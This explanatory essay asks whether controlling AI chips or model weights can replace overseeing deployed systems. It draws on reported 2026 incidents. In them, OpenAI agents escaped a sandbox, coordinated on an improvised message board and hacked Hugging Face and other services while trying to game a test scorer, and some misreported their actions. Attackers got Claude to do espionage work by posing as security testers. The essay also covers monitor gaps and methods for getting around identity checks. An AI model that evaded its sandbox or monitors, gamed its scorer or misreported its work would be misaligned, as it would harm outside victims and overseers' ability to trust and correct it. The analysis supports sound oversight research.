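# Whether controlling AI chips or model weights can replace controlling the AI system in use

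## Chips, weights and the running system: what each lets someone control

Upstream control of artificial intelligence (AI) means controlling the chips or model weights that an AI system depends on, instead of the system in use. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Examples of upstream control include a government restricting the sale of AI chips and a company keeping its weights on its own servers, where customers can't access them. Direct oversight means observing and controlling the deployed system, which is the model as people use it, together with its instructions, tools, users and surroundings.

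The chips and weights are often far from where the system acts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments and companies could govern AI at the point of use, describes a query that starts in one jurisdiction, goes to a provider headquartered in a second, and runs in a data centre in a third on chips from a vendor in a fourth. Whoever controls the chips may know little about what the query leads to, and the people affected by the result may have no control over the chips. How well the party controlling the chips can replace an overseer where the system is used depends partly on how the system's parts fit together.

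### Five layers and one request

The bottom layer is the chips, which do the processing, called compute, for training or running a model. The next layer is the weights, a file that does nothing until a machine loads it. The third layer is the service that runs the model. It accepts requests, passes them through the weights on the chips and returns answers, a process called inference.

The next layer, above the service, is the agent program with its tools. An agent is a program in which a model plans and takes actions through software tools over many steps, and engineers call the code around the model a harness. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) defines the harness as the infrastructure that mediates between a model's outputs and what happens outside the model. The fifth layer is the setting where the outputs take effect: files, databases and websites, and beyond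 them the people and machines that respond.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives an example that involves all five. An employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent program combines the request, photographs of the receipts, standing instructions and a list of tools into a message. One instruction might forbid submitting any expense without the user's confirmation. The program sends the message to the service, where the provider can check which account it came from, keep a record, and run a classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and can block them. The chips then do arithmetic with the weights to produce text.

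When the next step is to file a claim, the model's output is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the vendor and the amount, but the company's accounts have not yet changed. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In the most common arrangement, the customer's code reads the inputs, runs the operation and sends the result back to the service with the conversation so far. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the code returns that flag as the tool's result, and the model might next ask the employee for permission to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. A few tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead, where a single request can trigger several searches before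 the customer's code receives any response.

Different parties may hold each layer. The developer may own its chips or rent them from a cloud company. If it offers a hosted model, which customers reach over a network and which runs on servers the developer chooses, it keeps the weights to itself. The service may belong to a third company with its own rules. Ansari reports, for example, that Google's cloud platform keeps the prompts and responses of certain models for 60 days, whatever the models' developers do. The customer may write the agent program or use the developer's, and usually controls the setting. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, one person with a good enough computer can hold all five layers.

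Holders differ just as much in what they can observe. In the expense example, the service receives the request to file the claim and later whatever result the customer's code reports, but never the code itself. Only the employer can check the accounts to confirm that the right sum went to the right person.

### What an overseer can do

Direct oversight gives four abilities: seeing what the system does, preventing particular acts, changing its behaviour, and stopping it.

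Reconstructing what an agent did requires someone to have kept an ordered record of the model's responses, its tool requests and their results, which Liu calls a trajectory. Permission rules and approval steps can block an action after the model requests a tool but before the tool runs. For example, they can let an expense claim for lunch go through while holding a hotel bill for a manager's approval.

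An overseer who wants to change a system's behaviour without stopping its work can rewrite the instructions, take away a tool, swap in another model or retrain the weights. The easiest changes are all in the harness. Liu notes that much of an agent's working procedure is now in plain text files, which someone who knows the job can edit without retraining the model.

A limit on the number of steps or an operator's interrupt can stop the system, but stopping it partway through a task can cause errors. Liu warns that if a step is interrupted and the program then tries again, it can silently corrupt the operator's records, unless the tool can repeat an action without repeating its effect. Cutting the power to the chips would certainly stop the model, but it might also lead the company to pay an expense claim twice.

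The EU's AI Act requires something close to these four for high-risk systems. Under its human-oversight rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

Upstream control is a full substitute for direct oversight of a given use if it provides everything the overseer needs there. It is a partial substitute if it provides only some of the four abilities, or provides them for only some copies of the model. It is a complement if it makes direct oversight work better but cannot replace it. Attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity or of the software it is running, is often a complement. An overseer can use it to confirm that a server runs the approved model, but someone still has to read the logs.

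Ansari looked for hardware counterparts to twenty mechanisms for governing a model in use. Nine have one with a comparable function; for example, an off-switch built into the chip corresponds to the ability to suspend a deployment. Three more depend on hardware, such as a rule about where a model may run, which relies on chips that report their location. One has a counterpart that works on quite different principles. The remaining seven have none, including output filtering, permissions for an agent's actions, and control over its tools. Much of the second ability, preventing particular acts, is therefore beyond what chips can provide. This classification is one author's judgement, though. A second rater rechecked some of Ansari's scores, but only for how ready the mechanisms were for use.

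### The 2024 argument for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known argument for acting on chips, even if oversight works best close to the system. It compares compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds four properties that make compute easier to govern.

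Computing power is detectable, since large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others off it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Few firms make it. When Sastry and colleagues published their report, TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, ASML built the lithography machines that TSMC relied on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A trained model is much harder to control. Sastry and colleagues rated it low on detectability and quantifiability, and only medium on excludability, because people can copy and share a file at almost no cost.

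They also explained why rules on use would not be enough by themselves. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so regulators will struggle to find every deployment, and thieves or hostile states will not report theirs. Some harms also spread well beyond the place of use. For example, if a model designs a pathogen in one laboratory, anyone can pass it on. Still, they expected regulation of deployment to be part of any regime for the most advanced AI, so in the terms used above, they were arguing for a complement to such regulation.

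In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues caution that compute controls are "often a blunt tool" and that many of the proposed mechanisms had received only cursory investigation. They add that several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, a developer with an interest in the outcome, and call suspicion about this healthy.

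The argument for controlling chips was mainly about training. A training run for a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips, so an inspector has a chance of finding it. Inference looked less promising even then. Sastry and colleagues observed that inference for all users together takes many times more compute than training, but any one user may need little. They concluded that compute governance would work less well on small deployments, especially where the weights are easy to get.

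Since then inference has grown in importance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1:4 between training and inference compute and predicts that inference's share will grow. The ratio is second-hand, so it gives at most a rough sense of scale. Ansari describes three ways in which capability now arises after training: a model can spend more computation on each answer, a harness can turn a modest model into a capable agent, and compression can fit a model onto consumer hardware. The AI Act still presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it attaches no duty to the amount of inference.

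It is unclear whether this shift helps or hurts someone who wants to control chips or weights instead of the running system. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects that rapid growth of inference during deployment would make both open-weight models and securing closed weights less important. This is presumably because copied weights are less useful to someone who lacks the chips to run the model at full strength. That would favour controlling chips over controlling weights. But Ord also expects less need for the power-hungry data centres that made compute easy to detect, and the compression that Ansari describes lets some models run outside data centres altogether.

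### Four conditions

For a given use of a model, controlling the chips or weights could replace controlling the running system if four conditions all hold.

Controlling an item limits a use of AI only if that use needs the item. Restrictions on data-centre chips, for example, don't stop someone from running a model on a phone. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues did not expect phone-class chips to run the most powerful models, but that leaves many less powerful ones. Whether a machine can run a model depends largely on how much memory the model needs.

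Withholding weights or chips is an effective control only if the user can't get a good enough substitute. Withdrawing one copy of the weights achieves little if the user has another copy or can switch to a rival's model. Someone who never had the weights may also be able to reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Chips are harder to duplicate, but another seller may have the same chip in stock.

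To stop one use of AI, a controller must either be able to tell it from permitted uses or be willing to stop them all. Chips receive very low-level instructions, so at that level a fraudulent expense claim looks much like an honest one. Data-centre operators know how many chips a customer uses, when, and with how much internet traffic. According to Heim and colleagues, this can help to distinguish training from inference, but operators can't tell from it what an answer is for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track unusually large amounts of inference, but acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than watching for big training runs, because the companies would have to learn something about the purpose. A controller who cannot learn the purpose can still cut everybody off, if the harm is grave enough to justify the loss to honest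 users.

*The controller can act in time.* Refusing a request takes effect at once, but a ban on chip sales may not limit buyers until they need more chips, because the ones they already own keep working.

Take one model, and let the developer be the would-be controller.

| Where the model runs | Does the use need the controlled item? | Will another copy or supplier do? | Can the developer tell this use from others? | Can it act in time? |
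|---|---|---|---|---|
| On servers the developer chooses | Yes, for every request | Only a rival's model or a stolen copy | Often, from requests and answers | Yes, between one request and the next |
| In a customer's closed network | Yes, but the customer has the weights | The installed copy will do | Only if the customer shares its logs | Only with the customer's help |
| Anywhere, after an open download | Yes, but anyone can have the weights | Any copy will do | No | No, since it cannot recall a download |
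| On an edge device, such as a drone or phone, that runs the model on its own chips | Yes, but the device carries the weights | The copy on board will do | Not while the device is offline | Not before the device next connects |

The developer in the first row can tell uses apart because it also runs the service and can read the requests, which is already direct oversight. If it held only the weights, or only the chips, it would know much less about how the system was being used. The difference between the first and last rows was at issue in the 2026 dispute over cloud-only AI for the US military.

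The rows are different when the controller is a cloud company. If someone downloads an open-weight model and rents chips to run it, the company that owns the chips can end the rental. Sastry and colleagues had similar control in mind when they proposed that regulators who trace a harmful output to a model could have the compute provider shut the system down immediately. A cloud company has no such control over someone who runs the model on a suitable machine at home.

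Outsiders also have trouble with direct oversight in the lower rows. Ansari rated all twenty mechanisms against a state that runs a model on its own infrastructure and found none of them adequate. A model running offline on a private laptop has no provider to keep a log or apply a filter. A model can also leave the row where its developer put it. If thieves copy the weights of a hosted model, they can run it on their own chips, and the developer has no more control over that copy than over an open download.

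## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing its own model in its own research environment. OpenAI did not find out for another week. It had the weights, ran the agents, and decided what they should do and what they should be able to reach. Nobody had stolen the weights, and no outside customer took part. A developer in that position should find it easier than anyone else to control what its model does.

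### From the first warnings to the breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it runs such tests without the classifiers that guard its commercial products, so that it can measure everything the model can do. It relies instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and that only a few employees used. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to the research model.

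Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. OpenAI had not intended the agents to discuss anything, but they improvised a message board inside its research environment and used it to do so.

OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after a shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could request. Cyber tests resumed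 on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or grasp its significance.

Agents were on the internet again by 8 July. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

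Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without OpenAI's help. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but still could not identify the model.

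On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert that led OpenAI to suspect its own agents came two days later and concerned their activity inside OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. This match, along with other traces found in both companies' investigations, convinced OpenAI that its agents were the likely attackers. It said so publicly the next day.

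OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but it recognised the attack in them only after exchanging information with Hugging Face. The provider in the expense example similarly depends on the employer to check the accounts.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI also gave access to investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests they were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.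 Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough access to its models to analyse the transcripts quickly. Their investigation covered mostly 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they point out. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these "extremely restrictive terms" and called for access like that of US transport accident investigators. The figures for the message board therefore have some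 independent support, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, still comes only from OpenAI.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts misreported at least one action, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no tampering attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. It is unclear whether the two statements refer to the same logs. However, the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning and often described their plans in it openly, so anyone reading it during the attack would have had a good chance of noticing.

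### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI was slow to discover another breach besides the one at Hugging Face. On 18 June an agent looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened private files as well as public ones. OpenAI found this out on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Australian officials said that the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data. The harm was therefore small, but the government did not learn of the breach for 84 days, including the 30 days after OpenAI discovered it.

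In a third incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI noticed this incident within minutes.

| Incident in 2026 | When it began | When OpenAI knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Contact with an outside chatbot | 20 September | The same morning | 12 to 15 minutes |

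The improvement is probably due largely to the monitoring that OpenAI added between June and September. Previously, it had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which classifiers continuously check the model's internal activity as it writes. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring in all tool-using evaluations and all reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI had the same kind of control over the weights in September as in June, but its direct oversight of the models at work had become closer.

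Three incidents are too few to show how well the new system performs in general. Mediafax reports that after the September incident, OpenAI looked for similar ones and found some whose severity its monitors had underrated. In some cases, reviewers had taken an agent's failure to find what it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out.

OpenAI was also still dealing with the summer's events. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had found and used access keys for Department of Education data, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without instructions to do so. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.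 By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). This gives a rough idea of how much unauthorised activity a company can miss even when it runs all the agents involved.

Some of the earliest evidence was in OpenAI's training records. When the company reviewed them, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the runs that produced the research model, especially when the tools they needed were missing or broken. Some agents had earned rewards for this, so training had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI could have retrained the model at any time to correct it, but didn't know about the problem.

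### Stopping the runs, and what it cost

Once OpenAI knew, it could take steps that Hugging Face could not. On 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference with the research model and models derived from it. It then moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using.

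By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week or more, so these measures could only prevent further harm. OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, it identified another version of the model still in use and shut it down.

OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also suspended much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules, until it could move that work to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure only for the monitoring, which uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. The total cost can't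 be calculated from that figure because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, the company did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors.

The incident on 20 September showed that detecting a problem early doesn't guarantee stopping it quickly. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post without going online. It got through to the chatbot anyway, asked it for the capital of France as a test, and then sent 18 more requests. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times. The first outside answer arrived at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The automatic stop failed, which left staff confused about whether to end the run, and they ended it by hand at 12:34.

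A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that triggered such an alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the teams had followed that rule, the run would have ended at about 10:35. Infobae adds that an automatic stop will also halt work over false alarms, while the speed of a manual stop depends on the person operating it.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to the statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The network restrictions had failed, and other runs could have had the same gap. The pause stopped harmless runs as well as any harmful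 ones.

OpenAI began this pause without a government order and alone decided when to end it. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the pause's length as 11 days, evidently counted from the incident itself, since the wider pause became public only on 25 September. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had got out and planned to start again with a new training run. It told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

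During the break, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found before resuming training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

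In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop a run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that gives every research job an identification number. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If someone has cancelled the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails.

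OpenAI put the switch in the service that runs the models because researchers keep changing the code for individual jobs, whereas all the jobs get their output through a few standard routes. It found the layer below the agent program more dependable for stopping a system than the program itself, which supports upstream control, at least for that ability. But the rest of a cancelled job may keep running without the model, and OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has used the switch, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system gives the order. A switch like this might have ended the September run within a minute of the alert, but it would not have helped Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

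### Was OpenAI just careless?

A defender of upstream control could reply that the breach shows more about OpenAI than about the method, and that a more careful company with the same weights, chips and agents would have acted on the warnings in May or June. There is plenty of evidence for this. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, stresses that an OpenAI team saw the agents using a message board in May and neither halted the work nor told senior staff. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

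OpenAI also had better tools available. It offers customers an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on transcripts from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. In another experiment, using the standing instructions and agent program from OpenAI's commercial coding product cut the model's tendency to break into off-limits systems to less than 1% of its previous level. These results suggest that the breach was avoidable, though they are preliminary and come from OpenAI's own tests, which it ran when it already knew what to look for.

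OpenAI handled another case in 2026 much better. It gave a model built for long tasks to a limited group inside the company and monitored its use. The model repeatedly searched for ways around its restrictions, and in one test it did not follow an instruction to report its results only in Slack, a workplace chat program. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted access, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then brought the model back on a restricted basis. According to OpenAI, the new monitor follows each session from start to finish and can pause it for the user to check.

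OpenAI can fairly be called careless, but that doesn't show that controlling the weights and chips is enough. Being more careful would have meant watching the running system: reading the agents' reasoning, checking their actions before they took effect, and following up alerts. Equal care over the weights and chips alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because the weights were where they belonged and the chips were running a test that OpenAI had approved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July, too many for staff to keep up with simply by reading more. Oversight on that scale needs automatic monitors, which is why it uses so much computing power.

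OpenAI could have prevented the breach without observing the running system, by refusing to run the research model with tools until it was sure the sandbox was safe. But the company would have had to go without a test designed to reveal how dangerous its models are. It would also have had to judge correctly when the sandbox was safe, and it got this wrong on 7 July, when it resumed the tests, and again in September.

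Controlling every layer still helped OpenAI a great deal. It could install monitors, search millions of past runs and shut the model down, none of which Hugging Face or the Australian government could have done. This control was a strong complement to direct oversight. OpenAI's own staff had also set the tasks, so the company could compare what each agent did with what it was supposed to do. Developers often lack this advantage, because when a customer gives the instructions, the developer has to work out the purpose from the requests.

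## Spying and copying through Claude accounts, 2025–2026

Claude is a hosted model that customers use through accounts, choosing its tasks and running most of its tools themselves. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found that some customers were spies and others were rival AI companies trying to copy Claude's abilities. It closed accounts in both cases. The spies lost the model that had been doing most of their work, and the rivals also lost access but kept the answers they had already saved.

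### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group of customers was using Claude to break into computer networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

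The operators built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's network and looked for weaknesses. After a person approved the break-in, Claude tried stolen passwords, moved through the network and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. A person then decided what to take.

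Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each job also looked legitimate by itself, so Claude had little reason to doubt the story. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it went on for so long.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests. At peak times, several requests arrived each second, too fast for a person to type. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The estimate seems to cover running the attacks, not preparing them. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required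 a ton of human work* that building the program was the hardest part and that people had done it.

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it identified them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress under oath in December 2025. The transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is garbled at the crucial point, but he apparently said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. If so, up to 24 days may have passed between that attack and the last of the bans.

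The bans ended the operators' access to Claude but did not repair the victims' networks. In the database example, Claude also created a hidden user account that the attackers could use to return, and Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams. Anthropic could warn the victims, but only the victims could remove intruders who no longer needed Claude.

### What Anthropic could see

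Anthropic could learn a good deal from the operators' requests, Claude's answers, the reported tool results and the pattern of use. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The group's infrastructure and behaviour also overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets were ones that China's Ministry of State Security would probably have chosen. Anthropic had to infer who the operators were from this evidence because nobody had given a true name when opening an account.

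The program that combined the small jobs into an attack ran outside Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic could not see what the operators did with other software. The transcripts also did not reliably show what had happened, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, and an investigator reading the transcripts would have had to do the same.

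The purpose of a request can be harder to see than its content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed that the user was paying to talk to a human.

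A provider can also agree not to store the content of requests, an arrangement called "zero data retention" that some Claude customers use. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where it does not offer the model, and that used a zero-retention service to hide their requests. Anthropic now argues that providers need to keep at least basic records to offer their most advanced biological abilities safely. Without such records, the company still has the weights and can still close accounts, but it has much less information for deciding which ones to close.

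### Doubts about the report

Some security researchers did not believe that Claude had done as much as Anthropic claimed. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card calling the affair "a marketing stunt". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, other researchers had found that agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human help, and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old tools.

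That general doubt has weakened since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction. But they ran on newer models, so their success is not evidence of what Claude could do in September 2025.

Other critics complained that they could not check the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps the defenders who received them,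 but the public still cannot verify the account.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, the case is weaker evidence that Anthropic's monitoring works, because a group that tried to hide might have lasted longer. But Graham testified that the attackers had invested heavily in avoiding detection. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said only that China does not support hacking.

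Anthropic is therefore the only source for the number of targets, Claude's share of the work and the link to China. Graham's testimony was sworn, but it came from the same company and drew on the same investigation.

### Deciding who gets an account

Anthropic could have avoided some of this by knowing its customers better. It does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. If its systems detect signs of abuse, such as reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require account holders to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail to.

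*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese grey market that helps customers get around identity checks. Suppliers register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and make false identity documents. If a false document isn't enough, their agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the check in person, and someone else then uses the account. Services known as transfer stations relay customers' requests and conceal where they come from. Customers may pay 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because the operators exploit free trials and sell records of customers' conversations.

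Most buyers are not spies, and Uren mentions professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them. The market is hard to suppress because it would have plenty of customers even if no AI company were trying to copy Claude. Uren expects any measure short of an outright ban to have little effect. This is a commentator's forecast, but Anthropic's experience partly supports it. In May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, and the operator was back within days. The platform's developers had also arranged for a competitor's model to handle sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

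An identity check also doesn't help when the customer is genuine but a criminal has stolen their access. In one of Anthropic's cases, hackers stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking nationality is another problem, which arose when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

A stricter approach is to start with a short list of approved users. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in 2026 and gave early access through Project Glasswing, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic reports that it has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. Attempts are easier to notice when there are few users to watch, but the company can report only those it detects.

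Anthropic now also favours such programmes for advanced biology. In two cases involving toxins, its classifier let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to medicines. The company concluded that in highly technical fields a classifier can't reliably work out what the user intends. A provider that already knows the researcher and the institution has less to infer from the request. However, honest researchers without the right connections have to wait for access or go without it.

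### How distillation copies an ability

An AI company that wants to copy one of Claude's skills, such as writing software, prepares thousands of tasks that require it. The company sends them to Claude and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. It then discards the bad answers, sometimes after asking Claude to grade them. The remaining answers and their tasks form a training set.

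Next, the company trains its own model, called the student, to reproduce the answers of Claude, the teacher. The student works through each answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and the training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more probable. For a task *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, the training reduces this quantity:

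L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each of the teacher's tokens, given the task and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. After enough examples, the student starts to solve new tasks the way the teacher does. It never receives the teacher's weights and can be a much smaller model.

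The teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by generating tasks for the student model or grading its attempts. In both cases, the improvement is stored in the student's weights, which belong to the company that trained it.

Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to rivals secretly distilling its models in breach of its terms of service. A single request made for this purpose can look like any other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that a campaign becomes recognisable when tens of thousands of variations on a request arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A company that reads all the traffic can therefore sometimes detect distillation that it would miss by looking at requests one at a time.

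### The campaigns and the figures

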